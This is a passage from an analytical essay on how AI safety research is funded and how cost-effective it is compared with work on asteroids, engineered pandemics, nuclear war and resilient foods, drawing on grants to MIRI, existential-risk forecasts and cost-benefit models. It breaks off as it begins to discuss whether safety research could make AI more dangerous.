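When multifoliaterose questioned the Singularity Institute's priorities in 2010, hardly anyone was paying for work on AI risk. In early 2014 Open Philanthropy found that organisations working on global catastrophic risks in general had a few million dollars a year between them. The two largest were MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, with about $1.1 million each. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute, a charity, $10 million to pass on to researchers, which was about nine times MIRI's annual budget. In 2025, foundations gave about $10 million a week to AI safety.

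Private donors provide most of the known money for AI safety, whereas governments pay for most of the work on the older risks.

| Work | Year | Private money | Government money | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | About 2012 | $1.1 million | – | Its whole budget |
| Future of Humanity Institute | About 2012 | $1.1 million | – | Its whole budget, from all sources |
| AI safety | 2015 | $10 million | – | Musk's single gift, for several years' work |
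| AI safety | 2025 | $566 million | About $110 million | Eight foundations and funds; two British agencies |
| AI safety | 2026 (expected) | $1.85 billion | – | Thirteen foundations and funds, with some money for other risks |
| Asteroids | 2014 | Very little | $40 million | NASA's search for asteroids |
| Asteroids | 2024 | Very little | $250 million | NASA's budget request for planetary defence |
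| Pandemics | 2022–2024 | $60 million | $2.8 billion | Two foundations' gifts to one vaccine body; three American programmes |
| Nuclear war | 2020–2024 | $30–50 million | $2.5 billion | Foundation grants; American work against the spread of nuclear weapons |

The private totals for AI in 2025 and 2026 add up the estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants. They count some money twice, because some funds give through others. More than half of the 2026 total is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expects to spend on all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. Another $250 million is a guess at spending by the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November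 it had not published a list.

Without those two funders, the expected total for 2026 is about $600 million, nearly four times what the others gave in 2025. Even that total is uncertain. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* doubled half a year's growth to project $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. The November edition lowered the projection to $200 million.

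The government figure for AI covers only Britain's AI Security Institute, which gets about £66 million a year, and one year's share of the funding for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. AI companies are missing from the table because they rarely publish comparable figures. Their safety researchers often work on the same models as everyone else, so a company could count much of its research as safety or almost none of it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI closed the team within a year, and former employees told reporters it never got that much.

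The figures for the other risks are incomplete too. For pandemics, the private figure covers what the Gates Foundation and Wellcome pledged in 2022 to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, spread over five years. The government figure covers developing, buying and storing emergency medicines in the United States, and much of that money goes toward protection against known threats such as anthrax. For nuclear war, the total depends on what counts as prevention. The nine countries with nuclear weapons spend about $100 billion a year on them, and many of their defence officials would say that this spending prevents war. Private money for reducing nuclear risk has become scarcer because the MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest donors, decided in 2021 to stop funding this work.

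AI safety gets at least ten times as much private money as nuclear risk, but work on nuclear weapons and pandemics still gets far more government money.

### How much of the AI money pays for proofs

Very little of the money goes to proof-based work. The largest identifiable programme is ARIA's, at about £17 million a year, or roughly 3 percent of the 2025 AI safety funding in the table. Its main aim is now verified software and hardware. Ordinary science grants also fund university research on verifying neural networks, but AI safety totals leave these grants out.

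MIRI now spends almost nothing on the original problem. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for running the organisation and $2.3 million for research, most of it on policy rather than alignment.

One of the few funds close to the old programme pays for research on corrigibility, or designing an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. According to Manifund, it awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round in 2026, plus $75,000 in prizes for existing work. Work on proving that an AI's goals are good and will stay good probably receives well under 1 percent of AI safety money.

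Funders had already considered paying for proofs in 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) records that the call for proposals for Musk's money that year included ways to prove that a system has certain formal properties. It also included the harder question of whether a system with those properties might still behave badly. Later funders could have paid for proofs but mostly chose other work.

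### Why GiveWell said no

GiveWell's supporters often asked about the Singularity Institute, and Karnofsky first answered them in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

In the comments he explained that he could not say the institute's chance of success was above any threshold at all. A small chance alone would not have deterred him, and he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion early deaths if he trusted the numbers. He compared giving in such a case to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an unimaginably large reward. If a large enough promise can outweigh any amount of doubt, anyone can get your wallet by promising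 more.

Nick Beckstead, one of the commenters, replied that people sensibly act on tiny chances all the time. A voter in an American swing state has perhaps a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet voting isn't considered a case of Pascal's mugging. A one-in-10-million chance of cutting extinction risk by one percentage point reduces that risk by one in a billion on average. With 7 billion people alive, that is worth seven lives, before counting future generations. Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could achieve as much. Small probabilities are therefore no objection in themselves, but his argument doesn't address Karnofsky's doubt that the institute offered even this small a chance.

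In 2012 Karnofsky set out his case in full. His technical objections concerned the danger of trusting a proof, but he also had doubts about the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements and no clear goals that outsiders could hold it to. Its staff seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI or theory. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget.

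Karnofsky concluded that withholding donations would probably help the institute's mission more than giving them. He thought its approach, if it had any effect, was more likely to raise the risk from AI than to lower it, and that losing donations would give the institute a reason to improve. He didn't think being the only group working on an important cause was a good reason for support. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk put their money into a fund reserved for it and wait for a better option. Still, he thought the case for giving the institute some money was stronger than the case for its current budget.

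Muehlhauser agreed with many of the complaints about the institute's past and said he was already dealing with them. He thought it would be easier to reform than to replace, since it had spent years gathering donors, researchers and experience. It had done little research because a serious team would need at least a few million dollars a year, which the institute had never had. Withholding money would therefore stop the improvements Karnofsky wanted.

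They also disagreed about what to compare. Muehlhauser argued that AI was the most important risk and that the institute was well placed to reduce it. Karnofsky replied, correctly, that the institute had to compete with every charity seeking donations, and that a problem's importance is weak evidence of whether a donor can help solve it. He also thought that an organisation with a narrow research mission would be easier to judge, and the following year the institute moved in that direction.

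### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2016 he, Daniel Dewey and Beckstead, who had joined Open Philanthropy by then, had to judge the new research when they considered a grant to MIRI.

They organised an unusually thorough review. MIRI picked five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, reviewed the papers alongside seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make AI safer.

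According to Open Philanthropy, the reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers' discussion suggested that the five results together were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about getting a proof-checking program to reason about its own proofs, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have done. That paper was also one of the closest to the old idea of an AI that can trust its successors' proofs.

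The advisers generally didn't think solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced world-changing AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning is behind all the leading systems, so this judgement looks good.

The review had weaknesses. MIRI had predicted that without much longer discussions, reviewers would not be impressed, whether or not its research had made real progress. If MIRI was right, a bad review was weak evidence against the research, but funders also had no easy way to find out whether the research was good. The strongest of the five results, logical induction, got no outside review because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential.

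Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, turning down the option of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the grant for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of MIRI's papers: it might have misjudged the research, and few other people were working full-time on the alignment problem. MIRI had also described the problem in depth as early as 2001, attracted other researchers to it, and given a lot of staff time to the review.

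In October 2017, sooner than expected, Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was that a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) explains that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left the funder sceptical, but that it now saw a stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

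A committee set the size of the later grants by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) reports the first, which was $2.65 million over two years. The next, in 2020, was $7.7 million over two years. MIRI (2020) expected this grant and the remaining 2019 money to cover about 60 percent of its budget. About $1.5 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange.

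Open Philanthropy's four grants to MIRI totaled $14.6 million. The last was fifteen times as large as the first, although Open Philanthropy wrote in 2020 that its view of the basic pros and cons had changed little. The rising sums are poor evidence that the research was succeeding. It seems more likely that Open Philanthropy, which had plenty of money and few other groups to support, was betting that one unusual approach might turn out to be very valuable. Before the end of 2020, Soares wrote that MIRI's main new project had largely failed.

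MIRI has since become richer, with donors paying mainly for a campaign to stop superintelligence rather than for its earlier work. Its December 2025 fundraiser, the first in six years, raised $3.4 million, which was more than any earlier fundraiser but well short of the $6 million target. Then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together, these donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

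### Is neglect a reason to give?

In 2010, several of the institute's supporters argued that donors should choose AI because it received less attention than other risks. Economists would call this a case of diminishing returns. The first researchers in a field can take the most promising problems, while the thousandth has to make do with what is left. Suppose that each doubling of a field's money buys the same amount of progress. Then

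*value of the next dollar = k ÷ money already spent each year*

where k depends on how important the problem is and how much progress money can buy. In about 2014, NASA spent $40 million a year on finding asteroids and MIRI spent roughly $1.1 million on AI. If k had been the same for both, a dollar for MIRI would have done about 36 times as much good.

The value of k may differ between risks. In *Other Existential Risks*, multifoliaterose replied that a problem may get little attention because people know that nothing can be done about it. In that case k is close to zero, and a small budget suggests that more money would achieve little. multifoliaterose also doubted that AI was getting less than its fair share, since every existential risk was getting very little.

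Carl Shulman answered that it matters why a risk gets attention. Most existential risks attract money because of smaller, likelier disasters of the same kind. Governments pay for defences against engineered diseases because an ordinary attack could kill many people, rather than because of the small chance that one could kill everyone. They try to prevent nuclear war because of the expected casualties, whatever they think about the worst kind of nuclear winter. Asteroid funding fits this pattern too. In February 2013 a meteor about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, and NASA's asteroid budget roughly doubled the following year.

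In 2010, AI had no such smaller disasters, apart from early worries about military drones. Shulman's point therefore offers another explanation for the lack of money, without implying that the work is hopeless. It also means the large budgets for other risks may overstate what people spend on preventing extinction, since they can include things like a store of anthrax medicine, which does nothing against a new virus.

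The same reasoning applies within a field. When Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) discussed existential risk, Karnofsky said that if he trusted the official climate forecasts, he would hardly consider climate change as a cause, because the harm, though great, was already getting a lot of attention. He was more interested in geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), which might be needed if warming turned out much worse than expected. He thought warming that bad was fairly likely because he didn't find the forecasts very reliable.

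For AI safety as a whole, the argument from neglect is much weaker in 2026 than it was in 2010. AI now causes smaller disasters, such as cyberattacks and chatbots harming children, and these attract funding, as Shulman described. The OpenAI Foundation's work on AI resilience covers both. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a single grant of $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, about eleven times the total of those four grants to MIRI. In September it invited people to found new organisations, with $200 million or more for those that grow large enough, so it probably has more money than good projects to fund.

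Much more money could follow. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and the founders and employees of Anthropic hold about $370 billion for charity. Giving away a tenth of that each year would provide $37 billion a year for all causes. But TNW, a technology news site, pointed out that this makes funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies depend on the value of those same companies. If their shares collapsed, the budgets of many of their critics would collapse too.

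AI safety is still neglected in some ways. Governments spend far less on it than on nuclear weapons or pandemics, while AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres. Donations aimed at persuading governments to act may therefore still achieve a lot per dollar, as MIRI's recent supporters seem to believe.

Provably friendly AI is at least as neglected as it was in 2010, judging by its share of the money. But multifoliaterose's reply has become stronger, because ignorance can't explain the lack of money. Yudkowsky and Soares, who know the subject better than almost anyone, are among the fifteen people who evaluate applications to Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. That is far more than MIRI ever had for provably friendly AI, yet they think nobody should attempt technical alignment yet.

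But their main reason was that the work would take too long, not that nobody could do it. AI systems that find proofs quickly may since have shortened part of it. The hundred or so applicants to the corrigibility fund also suggest that more people want to do this research than are being paid to do it. These are good reasons to spend a few million dollars finding out whether the problem has become easier. Spending hundreds of millions would require evidence of progress on stating what to prove.

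## Which work buys more risk reduction for the money?

During the LessWrong debate about the Singularity Institute, one commenter supposed that unfriendly AI has a 60 percent chance of wiping out humanity, and that some other danger has a 10 percent chance of doing so even if AI turns out to be harmless. AI is then six times as dangerous, but people may be much less able to do anything about it. If work on friendly AI succeeds with probability a and work on the other danger succeeds with probability b, AI is the better choice only if 0.6a is greater than 0.1b, which means a has to be more than a sixth of b.

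Averting one catastrophe is worth little if another follows, which the commenter left out. If the two risks are independent, humanity has a 36 percent chance of surviving both (0.4 × 0.9). Removing the AI risk would raise this to 90 percent, a gain of 54 percentage points, while removing the other risk would raise it only to 40 percent, a gain of 4. AI work would then reduce more risk for the money if a were more than about 7 percent of b. This correction matters only because the AI risk is so high, at 60 percent, and it nearly disappears for risks of a few percent.

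A funder also has to consider cost:

*risk reduction per dollar = probability of the catastrophe × share of it that the work removes ÷ cost of the work*

Suppose that a $1 billion programme has a 1 percent chance of solving the AI problem, and a $100 million programme has a 2 percent chance of solving the other problem. The AI programme cuts total risk by 0.6 percentage points and the other programme cuts it by 0.2. But the AI programme costs ten times as much, so it removes only 0.06 points per $100 million, compared with 0.2 for the other programme.

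### How likely is each catastrophe?

The best-known list of probabilities is in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. These are personal judgements. Ord warned readers not to take them as precise and wrote that their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*).

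The Forecasting Research Institute used a more elaborate procedure in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) estimated the risks, argued about them in teams and revised their estimates. The institute paid for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so for distant dates it rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. It asked about diseases in a separate survey because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

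| Cause | A tenth of humanity dies (superforecasters) | Extinction (superforecasters) | Existential catastrophe (Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered diseases | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural diseases | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9% | 1% | 17% |

The superforecasters' figures, reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, are medians for the period up to 2100, and "extinction" includes any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors. Ord's figures run to 2120 and include the permanent loss of humanity's potential without extinction, so they should be somewhat higher. These differences can't explain why his estimate for engineered diseases is more than 300 times theirs.

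Experts were more worried about extinction than superforecasters were. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 6 percent. AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3 percent, and nuclear experts put the chance from nuclear war at 0.55 percent.

Under the LessWrong commenter's rule, the answer depends heavily on whose figures a funder uses. AI work buys more risk reduction for the money if its chance of success, divided by the other work's chance of success, is above the percentage in the table.

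| Figures used | Compared with work on engineered diseases | Compared with work on nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 33% | 1% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 3% | 19% |
| Superforecasters, a tenth of humanity dies | 38% | 188% |

With Ord's figures, AI work reduces risk more than nuclear work does, even if it is only a fiftieth as likely to succeed. But a funder who trusts the superforecasters and wants to prevent mass death, not only extinction, should choose AI work only if it is nearly twice as likely to succeed as nuclear work.

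Lists like these can also understate the value of preventing war. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord estimated that wars between great powers add more than one percentage point to existential risk over the next century, over ten times his figure for nuclear war itself. A war could, for instance, lead governments to develop new biological weapons or rush out an unsafe AI.

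Surveys of other groups give higher figures for AI. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Many of these 59 probably chose their work because they already thought the danger was high.

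Discussion does little to narrow the gap between these estimates. Few people changed their minds during the tournament. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for the evidence that would change their views the most. The worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics at 0.12 percent.

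There is some evidence about whether experts or superforecasters deserve more trust. In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. However, superforecasters are a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may simply know one another's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-range questions that could be checked by mid-2025. But participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

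That is a reason to doubt the lowest figures for AI. When the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. These medians cover only the people who answered a follow-up survey. AI is now advancing faster than the participants expected, so the higher figures are probably closer to what they would say today.

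How a question is asked can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. One of its employees thought this would affect experts and superforecasters less, since they have more settled views or more practice with probabilities, but the institute had not tested this.

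Experts and superforecasters largely agreed about extra spending, although they disagreed about the size of the risk. Both gave AI the largest share of an additional $10,000 and of 100 new researchers' time. But in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war first when dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world with no existing spending. They probably thought work on AI risk was underfunded, which was easier to argue in 2022 than it is now.

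### Problems of unknown difficulty

The chance that further research will succeed is even harder to estimate. People can roughly estimate the cost of giving every child a laptop, but they may not know within a factor of a thousand what it would cost to build a practical fusion reactor or write down human values precisely. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simple model for such problems.

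The model assumes that a problem is solved completely once total spending reaches some amount, and not at all before then. Nobody knows the amount, so every doubling of spending is equally likely to be the one that brings success, up to some upper limit b. If people have already spent z without success, the next small sum dz solves the problem with probability

*dz ÷ (z × ln(b/z))*

where ln is the natural logarithm.

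Suppose that people have spent $1 billion on a problem that will cost at most $1 trillion to solve. That leaves about ten doublings of total spending, each with about a 10 percent chance of containing the solution. A further $100 million would add a tenth to the spending so far. The maximum cost is 1,000 times the spending so far, and the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the formula gives the extra money a chance of 0.1 ÷ 6.9, or about 1.4 percent, of solving the problem.

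| Already spent | Upper limit | Chance that another $100 million solves it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 trillion | 7.5% |
| $1 billion | $100 billion | 2.1% |
| $1 billion | $1 trillion | 1.4% |
| $1 billion | $10 trillion | 1.0% |
| $10 billion | $1 trillion | 0.2% |

Raising the upper limit a hundredfold only halves the chance, so a funder doesn't need a good estimate of the limit. Past spending affects the chance much more. This supports the argument from neglect, because the model gives the same rule of diminishing returns. Benja Fallenstein and a colleague used a related model for the difficulty of building general AI. It has no upper limit but gives a similar result.

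But a problem may also have no solution at any price. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt accounted for this by multiplying the result by p, the probability that a solution exists below the upper limit. Past failure should lower p. Suppose p started at 50 percent and a soluble problem could cost anywhere from $1 million to $1 trillion. Spending $1 billion without success rules out half of that range on a logarithmic scale, so p falls to a third. The chance that the next $100 million succeeds is then about 0.5 percent, compared with 1.4 percent if a solution were certain to exist in that range.

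The model fits provably friendly AI badly in one respect, because its formula implies that success could come at any moment. No one has stated the theorem to prove, so the next few million dollars are very unlikely to bring success. Cotton-Barratt suggested an additional factor for such cases, which is close to zero for a project like sending people to other stars. Suppose that researchers have spent $100 million on provably friendly AI, the upper limit is $1 trillion and p is 10 percent. The next $10 million then has about a 0.1 percent chance of success. If the lack of a theorem makes early success ten times less likely, the chance falls to 0.01 percent. All of these inputs are guesses. AI can also now write proofs cheaply, so a dollar buys far more of that part of the work than it did in 2014.

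The value of a theory of friendliness also depends on a deadline, because the theory has to arrive before somebody builds an unfriendly superintelligence. In Cotton-Barratt's fusion example, by contrast, extra money is valuable because it brings the solution forward. The example assumes spending of $5 billion a year, benefits of $1 trillion a year, and a 50 percent chance of success by the time spending has grown a hundredfold. Each extra dollar then gives about $22 of benefit.

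The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) argued that extra work is worth more if people need the solution soon, because less work will have been done by then. That is true if researchers can work on the parts at the same time. If they have to do one step after another, as Soares suspected, they may have no chance of finishing before a close deadline.

### Resilient foods compared with AI safety

The most direct published comparison is *Long-term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022), by four researchers, two of whom had also published on AI safety. It estimates how much of humanity's long-term potential a dollar would save if spent on AI safety or on plans to produce food with little sunlight. It counts permanent damage as well as extinction, so a nuclear war could matter a great deal even if most people survived.

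The model has two versions. One uses Denkenberger's inputs and a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. The other uses the judgement of Anders Sandberg, a co-author of Ord's on the paper about flawed arguments.

| Average input for resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
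| Share of humanity's potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that the plans would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years for which the plans stay useful | 20 | 75 |

In Sandberg's version, a 0.5 percent risk of war each year for 75 years gives about a 31 percent chance of at least one. Multiplying that by 7 percent and then 20 percent gives about 0.4 percent of humanity's potential, for $40 million. Both versions also include smaller disasters that suddenly cut the world's harvest by about a tenth.

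The AI part starts with about a 5 or 6 percent chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It assumes that about 500 people will be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would prevent 3 percent of the bad outcomes. A new researcher costs $6 million over a career and, by attracting others, eventually adds 2.3 people to the field. After an adjustment for diminishing returns, each new researcher lowers existential risk by about one in 100,000.

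The team then ran the model up to 32,000 times, choosing each input at random from a wide range. The table shows how many times as cost-effective resilient foods were, on average, as AI safety, and the share of runs in which they were more cost-effective.

| Money for resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar in 2022 | 400 times, 98% | 100 times, 99% |
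| Average over the whole programme | 20 times, 92% | 10 times, 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times, 84% | 4 times, 93% |

The first dollars buy so much risk reduction because by 2022 people had spent less than $1 million directly on preparing these foods for a catastrophe. For AI safety, the model's estimate is for money added after the first $3 billion. Reaching that total seemed far off in 2022, but funders expect to spend well over $1 billion on AI safety this year alone.

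The ratios are less reliable than the percentages, as Denkenberger and colleagues also thought. Multiplying Sandberg's average inputs by hand makes resilient foods about 70 times as cost-effective as AI safety, instead of the published 10, probably because a few extreme runs raise the average for AI.

To reverse the result for the next dollar, they had to set three inputs to the pessimistic end of their ranges at once in the survey version, and five in Sandberg's version. However, they changed only the inputs for food. Replacing the 5 or 6 percent risk from AI with the 25 percent from the February 2026 survey makes AI safety about 4.5 times as valuable. Food's advantage at the 100 millionth dollar then almost vanishes, though the next dollar is still at least 20 times as valuable when spent on food.

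The survey is the weakest part. Only 8 of the 32 researchers answered. Two of the eight had co-written the paper, and four had links to ALLFED, the organisation that promotes resilient foods and ran the survey. The questions also assumed that a nuclear war would reduce humanity's potential and that the plans would help. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledged these biases and said their uncertainty about the distant future was greater than any in the model. Sandberg's version gets similar results without the survey, which makes them more persuasive, but it uses the same model structure.

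The calculation compares the value of extra dollars spent on resilient foods and on AI safety, so it doesn't show that resilient foods should get more money in total. A companion study, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues' *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, recommends substantial spending now on preparing for a collapse of electricity or industry, yet concludes that AI safety is more important and should receive more money overall.

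Neither study estimates the value of proof-based research. The assumption that doubling the work would prevent 3 percent of bad outcomes covers all kinds of AI safety, including tests and monitoring that companies can use right away. A funder who applied it to provably friendly AI would be assuming that proof-based research works as well as AI safety work in general, which critics doubt.

### Asteroids and engineered diseases

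Estimates for asteroids and biosecurity look much less favourable. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Jason Matheny considered a $20 billion system for finding and deflecting asteroids. He assumed that it would cut the chance of extinction from an impact this century from one in a million to one in two million, and that 10 billion people would live on Earth for another 1.6 million years if no such extinction occurred. The system would then save an average of 8 billion years of life, at $2.50 per year of life.

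Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie made a similar calculation in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). They assumed that $250 billion spent over a century on better defences against disease would cut the risk of extinction from engineered diseases by 1 percent of its starting value. Their highest estimate of that risk was 2 percent in a century, so the spending would lower it by 0.02 percentage points.

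Converting all the estimates to the same unit makes them easier to compare.

| Work | Source | Reduction in existential risk per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid defence | Matheny | 1 in 40 billion |
| Defences against engineered diseases | Millett and Snyder-Beattie, highest risk estimate | 1 in 1.25 billion |
| AI safety | Denkenberger and colleagues | 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Resilient foods | Denkenberger and colleagues, survey version | 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 500 |

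The estimates in this table use different methods, so they don't form a reliable ranking. Millett and Snyder-Beattie deliberately chose cautious figures to show that the spending would be worthwhile even under those assumptions. Denkenberger and colleagues used broad ranges that include very optimistic values. At the top of their range for resilient foods, the first $100 million would save a fifth of humanity's future, which is hard to believe. Denkenberger and colleagues also counted losses short of extinction, which Matheny did not.

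The low figure for asteroids is the most reliable. It depends mainly on how rarely large asteroids hit the Earth, which scientists can estimate from craters and surveys of the sky. Astronomers have found nearly all the large ones since Matheny wrote, so a dollar spent on asteroids now buys even less protection against extinction.

### How much should a country spend on AI risk?

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimated how much the United States should spend to reduce AI risk, without comparing it with other dangers. He counted only people alive now. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person.

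The amount worth spending to reduce a risk depends on how well the spending works, as well as on the value of avoiding the risk. Jones's main example assumes a 1 percent chance that AI causes extinction in about ten years. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's national output would remove half of the removable part. Even so, the best choice in this example is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year until the danger has passed. When Jones tried 10 million combinations of assumptions, with risks between 0 and 2 percent, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of output. For comparison, reduced activity during the Covid-19 pandemic cost the country about 4 percent of output.

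In about a third of the combinations, though, the right amount to spend was nothing. As a rough test, Jones multiplies the value of removing all the removable risk, in years of output, by the share of that risk that spending a year's output would remove, and then by the number of years available. If the result is below 1, spending isn't worthwhile. In the main example it is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10, or 3. With the superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.38 percent instead of 1 percent, it falls to about 1.1, so spending would be barely worthwhile even if all of that risk fell within the next ten years.

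One percent of American output is about $300 billion a year, hundreds of times what foundations and governments are known to have spent on AI safety in 2025. Jones makes a good case that spending this much isn't absurd if the risk is near 1 percent and money can reduce it. But Jones assumes the spending would be effective and doesn't say what it would buy, and nobody knows how to spend that much on AI safety, let alone on proofs.

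### Small probabilities and huge stakes

One worry about calculations like these is that they favor almost any project that might conceivably affect extinction over almost any project that helps people today. Under Matheny's assumptions about the future, humanity has 16 million billion years of life ahead of it, so lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth 16 million years of life. Yet nobody can tell whether a project lowers the risk by one in a billion, by one in a trillion, or not at all. Karnofsky raised this worry when he compared donations to the Singularity Institute to Pascal's Mugging.

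Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, accept part of the objection. They agree that a democratic government can't base policy on the enormous number of future people, because that argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. But they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for road safety, is enough to support spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's results agree with this, since they give no value to future generations. So do some of Denkenberger's, which put the cost of saving a life today through AI safety at $16 to $12,000. That range overlaps with GiveWell's estimate of $900 to $7,000 for good health charities.

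The size of the future matters even less when a funder compares two ways of preventing extinction, such as friendly AI and asteroid defence. Both would save the same future, so its value cancels out, though it matters a great deal in choosing between friendly AI and malaria nets. The choice between friendly AI and asteroid defence depends instead on the chance that each makes a difference. The objection has more force there, because a small absolute error in a tiny probability can be a very large proportional error.

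The 2011 LessWrong post *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* assumes that AI has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, that one randomly chosen researcher will make the crucial discovery, and that everyone will survive if that researcher takes safety seriously. It also assumes that a hundred good papers, at $100,000 each, would convince 30 percent of researchers to take safety seriously. Each dollar would then reduce the risk of extinction by three in a billion. The post equates this to "a little over two expected lives saved", but with 7 billion people alive, the correct figure is 21.

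The author was "instantly suspicious" of such a good result, but said that only another thousandfold reduction would spoil it and that no reason for one was apparent. Readers soon suggested several problems. Yudkowsky pointed out that caring about safety doesn't give anyone the ability to build a friendly AI. A convinced researcher might give up, but the next one would make the discovery. Another commenter added that careful projects tend to lose races to reckless ones. If each of these three problems cut the benefit by a factor of ten, together they would cut it by a factor of a thousand.

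A funder who picks the highest of many rough estimates should expect it to be too high, because the highest estimate is often the one with the most optimistic errors. This applies to resilient foods as much as to AI. It is a reason to check the steps of a calculation, but not to treat every small probability as zero. Doing so would also mean rejecting asteroid defence, where the risk is tiny but well measured.

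### Could the research make AI more dangerous?

Money for friendly AI might even increase the risk, since some of the knowledge needed to make an AI safe may also help people build one. Ozzie Gooen and Justin Shovelain's 2015 paper *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* works out how much of this side effect would be acceptable.

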